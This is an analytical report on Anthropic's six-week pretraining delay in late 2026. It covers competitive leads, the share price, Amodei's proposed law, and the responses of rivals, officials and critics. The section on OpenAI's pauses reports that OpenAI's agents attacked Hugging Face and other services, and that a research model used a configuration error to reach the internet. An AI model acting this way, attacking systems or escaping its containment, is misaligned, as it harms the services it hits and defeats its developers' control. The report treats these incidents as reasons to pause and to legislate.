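It isn't clear what Anthropic has done with the computing power. If it served customers with it, the delay has brought in some money. If it researched better training methods, it will start its January run with those methods, and the delay will have slowed AI progress by less than six weeks. The company gave up the full value of the six weeks only if it used the computing power for safety research or left it idle.

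### Six weeks measured against Anthropic's lead

Anthropic was ahead when Amodei announced the delay. On November 17 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 was the other leading American model family. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind.

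Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was narrow. On Anthropic's own ability score, Fable 5.2 got 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra got 176.4. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the real gap may have been even smaller.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

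| Six weeks compared with | Share or size | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A three-month lead over US rivals | 46% | "A few months" means three, Anthropic makes no progress and its rivals keep their usual pace |
| A six-month lead over Chinese models | 23% | The same, with the lead at the low end of Amodei's range |
| A twelve-month lead over Chinese models | 12% | The same, with the lead at the high end |
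| Sixfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 23% | Growth is steady, and the industry's rate applies to Anthropic |

The first three percentages could be too low, since "rarely more than" describes the largest usual lead. If Anthropic was only two months ahead of OpenAI, six weeks is 69% of that lead. Anthropic's lead over China in hacking may already have been short, given how close GLM-5.3 had come to Mythos by October.

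But the assumption that Anthropic makes no progress matters more, and it is plainly false. If the company kept improving its models at half its usual speed, it would lose three weeks of a three-month lead, or 23%. Its rivals weren't all moving at full speed either, since OpenAI had held back a large training run in the autumn.

The last row of the table instead measures six weeks of progress in algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Six weeks is 42/365 of a year, so it grows by a factor of 6^(42/365), or about 1.23, in that time. A company can then get as much from its chips as it would previously have got from 23% more of them.

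Because Anthropic continued its research, that 23% partly makes up for the delay, though it would be a loss for a company that had stopped all research. A run that starts in January can use methods that didn't exist in November, so customers who wait should get a slightly better model than the one Anthropic would otherwise have trained. The company's position against OpenAI improves much less, because OpenAI's researchers have had the same six weeks to find better methods.

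The best public Claude model's ability score rose 9.5 points from June 9 to November 9, or about 2.6 points every six weeks. Fable 5.2 was 3 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a complete six-week stop would have used up most of Anthropic's public lead.

Both companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic's November model is 9.9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's November model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, down from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies measure loss on different data.

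OpenAI is also improving its pretraining unusually fast. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as quickly since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Its models' ability scores haven't sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. If those gains eventually show up in finished models, putting off pretraining now will hurt Anthropic's lead more than it would have when OpenAI was improving more slowly.

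In the post that Nesov answered, backslashN worried that frontier models now need so little computing power that international agreements can't control them by monitoring large clusters. The low computing requirement may also make any lead harder to keep, because a rival with fewer chips can train a comparable model once it learns the methods.

Anthropic's lead also matters to Amodei's argument that a safety-focused company can raise standards across the industry. In the November essay, he wrote that the leading company can do this more effectively, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. By his account, a smaller lead weakens Anthropic's influence but also reduces some of the pressure on other companies.

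### Whether Anthropic would have waited anyway

All these calculations assume that Anthropic lost six weeks. The actual loss could be smaller if the delay fell in a natural break between training runs, as one LessWrong commenter suspected.

The charts that Kaplan published afterwards make some kind of break plausible. A new run in January would follow the November model by about two months, the same interval as between the September and November models. But the charts show when models existed, not when Anthropic began pretraining them, and some of the points may be stages of the same run.

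Hardware is another possible reason to wait. Nesov guesses that the delayed model is larger than Fable and would need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the 10^26 that most of this year's Claude models stayed under. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would take more than a year to do that. A run of that size needs a much bigger or newer cluster, and if Anthropic's wasn't going to be ready until the middle of December, it would have had to wait for half of the six weeks anyway. Nesov didn't draw this conclusion, which rests on his guess about the model's size.

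Several commenters defended the company, including RogerDearnaley, who pointed out that the delay was only one of several sacrifices and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. This reply is partly right. Moving pretraining engineers gives up little, because they have less to do between runs. But Anthropic also moved reinforcement learning and inference engineers, who are busy whether or not a pretraining run is under way.

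Another commenter, Afterimage, argued that faking a pause would lose Anthropic the public's trust for very little gain, unless the company was within a few months of superintelligence. Like the earlier point about whistleblowers, this argument counts against a fake pause but not against a real one that was conveniently timed.

Anthropic could settle most of the question with records it presumably has:

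- **The original start date.** A training plan written before the decision would show when the run was due and how firm that date was.
- **Hardware deliveries.** If the cluster was ready in November, the wait was a choice.
- **The starts of earlier runs.** If Anthropic usually leaves two months between large runs, a two-month gap this winter is nothing special.
- **Use of the machines.** Logs from November and December would show whether the computing power went to post-training, capabilities experiments, customers or safety work.

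The last item is the most likely to become public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it splits its computing power and said that outside evaluators would monitor such figures. A second snapshot covering December would be informative, especially because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of that split.

For now, the best guess is that the delay was real but set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because the company was probably not ready to start its next model immediately after producing its strongest one. But Amodei has publicly committed to a January date that he may have to push back, which would be odd if the break was coming anyway.

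### The share sale and the rise on November 30

Investors had owned Anthropic's shares for less than two weeks when they learned of the delay. The company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, and its shares began trading on November 19. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that the shares fell 6% before the market opened the next morning. The debut made Anthropic one of the most valuable companies in the United States but didn't revive investors' enthusiasm for AI shares in general.

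On November 30, after Anthropic had announced the delay, its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Neither Nolan nor ABC News quoted an analyst on the reason, and the encryption rumours may account for part of the rise.

Investors might not have minded the delay. In September The Straits Times reported that rising interest rates had made them more concerned about when AI companies would turn a profit, and that Anthropic was debating how to balance spending on new models against profitability. Putting off a large training run may push some costs into the next year. Investors also expected the technical lead to keep passing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and thought that large companies were slow to change suppliers, so losing six weeks of lead may not have mattered much to them.

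Anthropic's sales supported that view. Its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Six weeks of sales at Anthropic's July rate come to about $7.5 billion, and the pretraining delay doesn't interrupt them because every existing model stays on sale.

Because of the rumours, the price is still poor evidence that the delay did Anthropic little harm. On December 4, Xinhua reported a deepening sell-off in AI shares in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), which makes it harder to judge the delay's effect from later prices.

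### What the release pause and the staff moves could add

The release pause probably puts more revenue at risk than the pretraining delay does, because it keeps Anthropic from selling a model its staff already use. The unreleased November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a bigger step than either of the last two Fable upgrades. Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss on his chart is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally.

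If OpenAI releases its November model first, Anthropic could lose first place among publicly available models while still having a stronger one unreleased. Some customers would switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between AI models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in one week of September, within about two weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch. That hadn't happened in more than two and a half years. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was already looking to reduce its use of Claude as it developed its own models.

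Large companies with long contracts are slower to leave, so in a pause of a few weeks Anthropic might lose mainly the customers who can switch most easily. A pause that lasted into the spring would be more serious, because rivals would have time for a full round of new releases.

The staff moves affect research more than sales. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, counting only the computing power a company uses for research. Tadepalli takes the formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It reflects the idea that research needs both people to come up with ideas and computers to test them.

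If Anthropic moved 10% of its capabilities workforce to safety and changed nothing else, the formula gives 0.9^0.55, or about 0.944, so capabilities research would slow by 5.6%. If it moved only 3%, research would slow by 1.7%. These figures are rough. Labour in the formula includes work done by AI, which would make the loss smaller, but Anthropic also moved several senior leaders, which would make it larger.

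The computing power freed by the delay could cancel the slowdown from losing staff. A 14% increase in computing power for research would make up for losing 10% of the workforce, and a 20% increase would make capabilities research about 2% faster than before, even with fewer people. Under this formula, Anthropic's use of the freed machines matters more than the number of people who changed teams.

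That compensation lasts only until January, when Anthropic takes the machines back for the new run. The staff may not return so soon, since Anthropic has moved at least the first group indefinitely. A 5.6% slowdown delays research by little more than two days over six weeks, but by about 20 days over a year. If the engineers stay in safety work for two years, Anthropic will have lost about as much capabilities research as it would in a complete six-week stop.

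## How rivals, officials and critics responded by early December

Amodei hoped that other companies and Congress would follow Anthropic's example. In the November essay, he presented the measures as a way to show that Anthropic believed in the law he was proposing. He uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how one company's good practices spread to others.

### The race to the top

The theory dates from Anthropic's founding. In this view, the danger from AI depends heavily on how companies build it, so a careful company at the frontier can make everyone's models safer if competitors copy its practices. Competitors can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

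Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Amodei asks the recruits to send the message, and rivals hear it only from people who preferred Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates need to fit in at Anthropic, so some may cite a practice to help get the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

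The response to Amodei's September essay is better evidence. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's same-day reply, in which he called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Recruiting can't explain such a quick response, but publicity might. However, Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace the frontier, so the company may already have been heading that way.

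It is harder to get rivals to copy a delay than to get them to take in evaluators. A company that takes in evaluators gives up some desks and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. If it copies the delay, it loses six weeks, whereas a rival that doesn't will gain on Anthropic. Recruits and customers would have to care a great deal about the delay to offset that gain. Amodei seems to accept this limit, since he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

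### The law Amodei proposed

The essay outlines a federal law with five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Anthropic had long supported such requirements for models on commercial release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outside organisations would check the models and the companies' safety work.
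- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would take in outside testers, as Anthropic has.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** This part continues Amodei's September call for governments and industry to control the overall pace of AI together.

The government could also block training or releases. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz criticizes much else in the essay but strongly agrees with Amodei about the states and liability.

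The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The difference matters because Anthropic has been launching a new top model every 72 days on average. If it finished training them that often, the wait would determine how much of each 72-day cycle its researchers could spend working with the newest model.

| Wait after training | Days researchers could use the newest model | Share of the cycle |
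|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| 14 days | 58 | 81% |
| 60 days | 12 | 17% |
| 90 days | 0 | 0% |

With a 90-day wait, each model would have a successor before researchers could use it, so they would always be working with an older one. In practice, the rule would probably lengthen the cycle, as intended. Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves most of the cycle unaffected.

This was Anthropic's second attempt that autumn to influence federal law. In October its own draft bill leaked, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They were described as "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that the backlash put a company with a reputation for promoting safety on the defensive. Anthropic promised to revise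 the bill.

The power to block training and releases addresses that complaint in principle. But the November essay offers only an outline, and advocates had objected to a draft, so they will need to see the new wording, including how much evidence the government must have before it can stop a model.

### OpenAI's pauses and its proposal for limits

OpenAI had already paused training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and also broke into four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company stopped some of its training for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

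OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traces the problem to a flaw involving DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Training resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause, with tighter controls on internet access.

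| Company | What it held back | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks, but longer for the largest reinforcement learning runs | The attack on Hugging Face and other services |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

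Anthropic's delay is nearly four times as long as OpenAI's September pause. But each day of OpenAI's pause probably set the company back more, because OpenAI stopped both training and testing its strongest models, while Anthropic can keep improving the models it has.

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

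Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

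Perplexity is calculated directly from a model's loss on text, so it shares the weakness that Kaplan pointed out in limits based on pretraining loss. For instance, a limit set between the perplexities of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary under the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what would bind OpenAI today, but the principle could become a real limit if someone outside the companies chose the thresholds and judged the safeguards.

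OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had also argued for common requirements for when companies could keep scaling up their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* pointed to the tension between his warning that scaling might have to pause and OpenAI's use of AI to speed up its research.

OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that the industry needs shared limits, but not on what to limit. OpenAI's proposal would limit a model's capabilities until its developer has proved the safeguards, while Amodei's speed limit would restrict how soon a developer may use a model to build its successor. A law could do both, but lawmakers would have to choose measures that the companies dispute.

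### Google DeepMind and the other developers

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major reason for the company's progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains that AI systems help DeepMind's scientists design, train and debug the next generation of systems. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between October 13 and November 18.

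Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process ran on its own, and said Google would never fully give up human oversight. So DeepMind was describing something short of the full recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent, and similar to how Anthropic's own staff use Claude. But Kavukcuoglu presented the faster releases as an achievement, and Amodei's law would slow the process behind them. Google released all four Gemini 4 models within 36 days, which is shorter than the shortest wait Amodei suggests. If Google used each model to build the next, it couldn't have kept that schedule under such a law. The models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, though, so Google may have developed them side by side.

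On November 30, DeepMind's co-founder and chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis wrote that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", which doesn't commit DeepMind to a delay or any particular rule. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) overstates his endorsement by including it among the AI companies' pleas to be slowed down or stopped.

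Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". He didn't announce a pause either.

VandeHei and Allen write that all the top labs spoke out within hours, but their list includes no statement from Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. Musk had backed Amodei's direction in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) says the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that same day. Companies that seldom agree had therefore readily supported slowing down in general, but this support didn't commit any of them to a date or a length of time.

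An American law wouldn't directly control how Chinese companies train their models, and the race to the top depends on companies competing for the same recruits, customers and press coverage. Chinese developers share few of these with Anthropic, which refuses to sell to companies based in China. Amodei looks to governments instead. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and wants the United States to keep its export controls.

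### David Sacks, Congress and the White House

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the proposed law obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many businesses making small custom models can't.

If the rules cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, would lose about 0.015%. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary, asked who stood to benefit most from the rules.

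The objection's strength depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei proposes rules for frontier models, and a business that adapts a small model for its own use isn't building one. Congress could define frontier models to exclude such businesses, but that may get harder because developers now need less computing power to reach the frontier. A legal threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model could also cover some small companies.

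VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download and alter them. This challenges Sacks's view of the risk, but it is also a reason to regulate more developers, which makes his worry about costs more serious.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the law better than others. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so making these mandatory would add little to its burden. The 60- to 90-day wait would hurt Anthropic a great deal, because it gains so much from using its newest models in research. A start-up that doesn't build frontier models would have no model to delay. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for such a rule unless it expected the rule never to pass.

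Sacks had made a different argument in September, that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The pretraining delay is a partial answer, since Anthropic has now slowed something down without permission. It also shows the limit of his point, because Anthropic can delay only its own models.

Sacks's post was the closest the administration came to responding in the first days after the essay. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had found that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. At the end of that month, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the September essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

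The government already has some power over AI companies. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on the market. Amodei is asking for government authority that would apply from the start of training, and for rules that companies could read in advance.

In Congress, Representative Casar had already asked Anthropic whether it would hold back training runs comparable to the one OpenAI had stopped. The pretraining delay in effect does this for one run. Lotz pointed out that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. A law might therefore have a better chance in 2027, but the delay is due to end in January, long before Congress is likely to pass one.

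### Whether Anthropic's lead makes AI safer

Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top itself. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and it draws other companies into both races. He considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks better safety practices don't make up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could encourage good practices from second or joint first place.

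Amodei replies that a leading company pulls the others up with more force. He also points to Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. That record shows that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices, but not whether the industry would have moved more slowly without it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators suggests that rivals pay attention to Anthropic, though nobody has measured how much less attention they would pay if it were second.

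The pretraining delay could be seen as a small step towards what Mowshowitz wants. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI is narrow enough that actually losing six weeks could erase it. If rivals kept copying Anthropic's safety practices even after it lost that lead, the case for staying in front would be weaker.

This reflects a deeper disagreement about how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz summarises this as a belief in operational excellence and moderate caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If the same is true of much stronger models, six weeks of work on cleaner data and better security is time well spent. If aligning such models requires a scientific advance that nobody has made, careful work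 on existing methods won't be enough, and six weeks is very little time to find a new one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade him.

### Whether slowing down alone hands the lead to others

The opposite worry is that Anthropic has done too much by itself, because if only careful companies slow down, careless ones will eventually build the most powerful models. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it calls for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and it says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

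The worry is easy to exaggerate for a single six-week delay. Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime, and Amodei believes that American companies are far enough ahead of Chinese ones to take reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which Mowshowitz also supports based on what he knows about them.

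The objection is stronger against the proposed law, which would slow all American companies alike but could let China gain on them. In Lifland's forecasting model, a 14-day wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If the effect grew in proportion, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by two to three months. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months, so the wait could use up between a sixth and a half of it. Lifland didn't make this calculation, and the real effect may not be proportional. But the possible loss helps explain why Amodei wants export controls alongside the speed limit. Without them, his law would be much harder to reconcile with his insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

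### Who should set the limits

Karpf had argued in September that the AI industry shouldn't shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He compared embedded evaluators without government enforcement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

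The November essay answers part of this objection, because Amodei now asks for mandatory rules and for a government that can overrule his company. Karpf would presumably still object that Amodei is the one proposing the rules, and the leaked bill is a good example of the danger in that.

It is also an example of outsiders correcting a company's proposal, because Anthropic agreed to change the bill after they read it. Lawmakers will need technical knowledge that exists mainly inside the companies. They can take the companies' advice and still write the law themselves, as long as independent experts see the draft early enough to object.

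Anthropic sets its own limits until Congress acts. Sacks and Karpf both suspect that Amodei's proposals favour his company, but they want nearly opposite remedies. Sacks would spare small developers the cost of new rules, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules on the industry. Amodei therefore can't satisfy both by revising a single bill.

### Whether any rival had matched the delay

As of December 5, no other frontier developer had publicly matched Anthropic's pretraining delay. OpenAI had come closest with pauses that began before Anthropic's, but it had resumed training its most capable models two months earlier. Neither OpenAI's new proposal nor the statements from Google DeepMind and Microsoft included a new pause.

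Five days is too short to judge the race to the top. Recruits take months to choose between companies, and a board might need several weeks to agree to postpone an expensive training run. Rivals may also doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying, if the delay fell in a natural gap between runs. One of them could already be holding back a run without having announced it, as Anthropic was for part of November.
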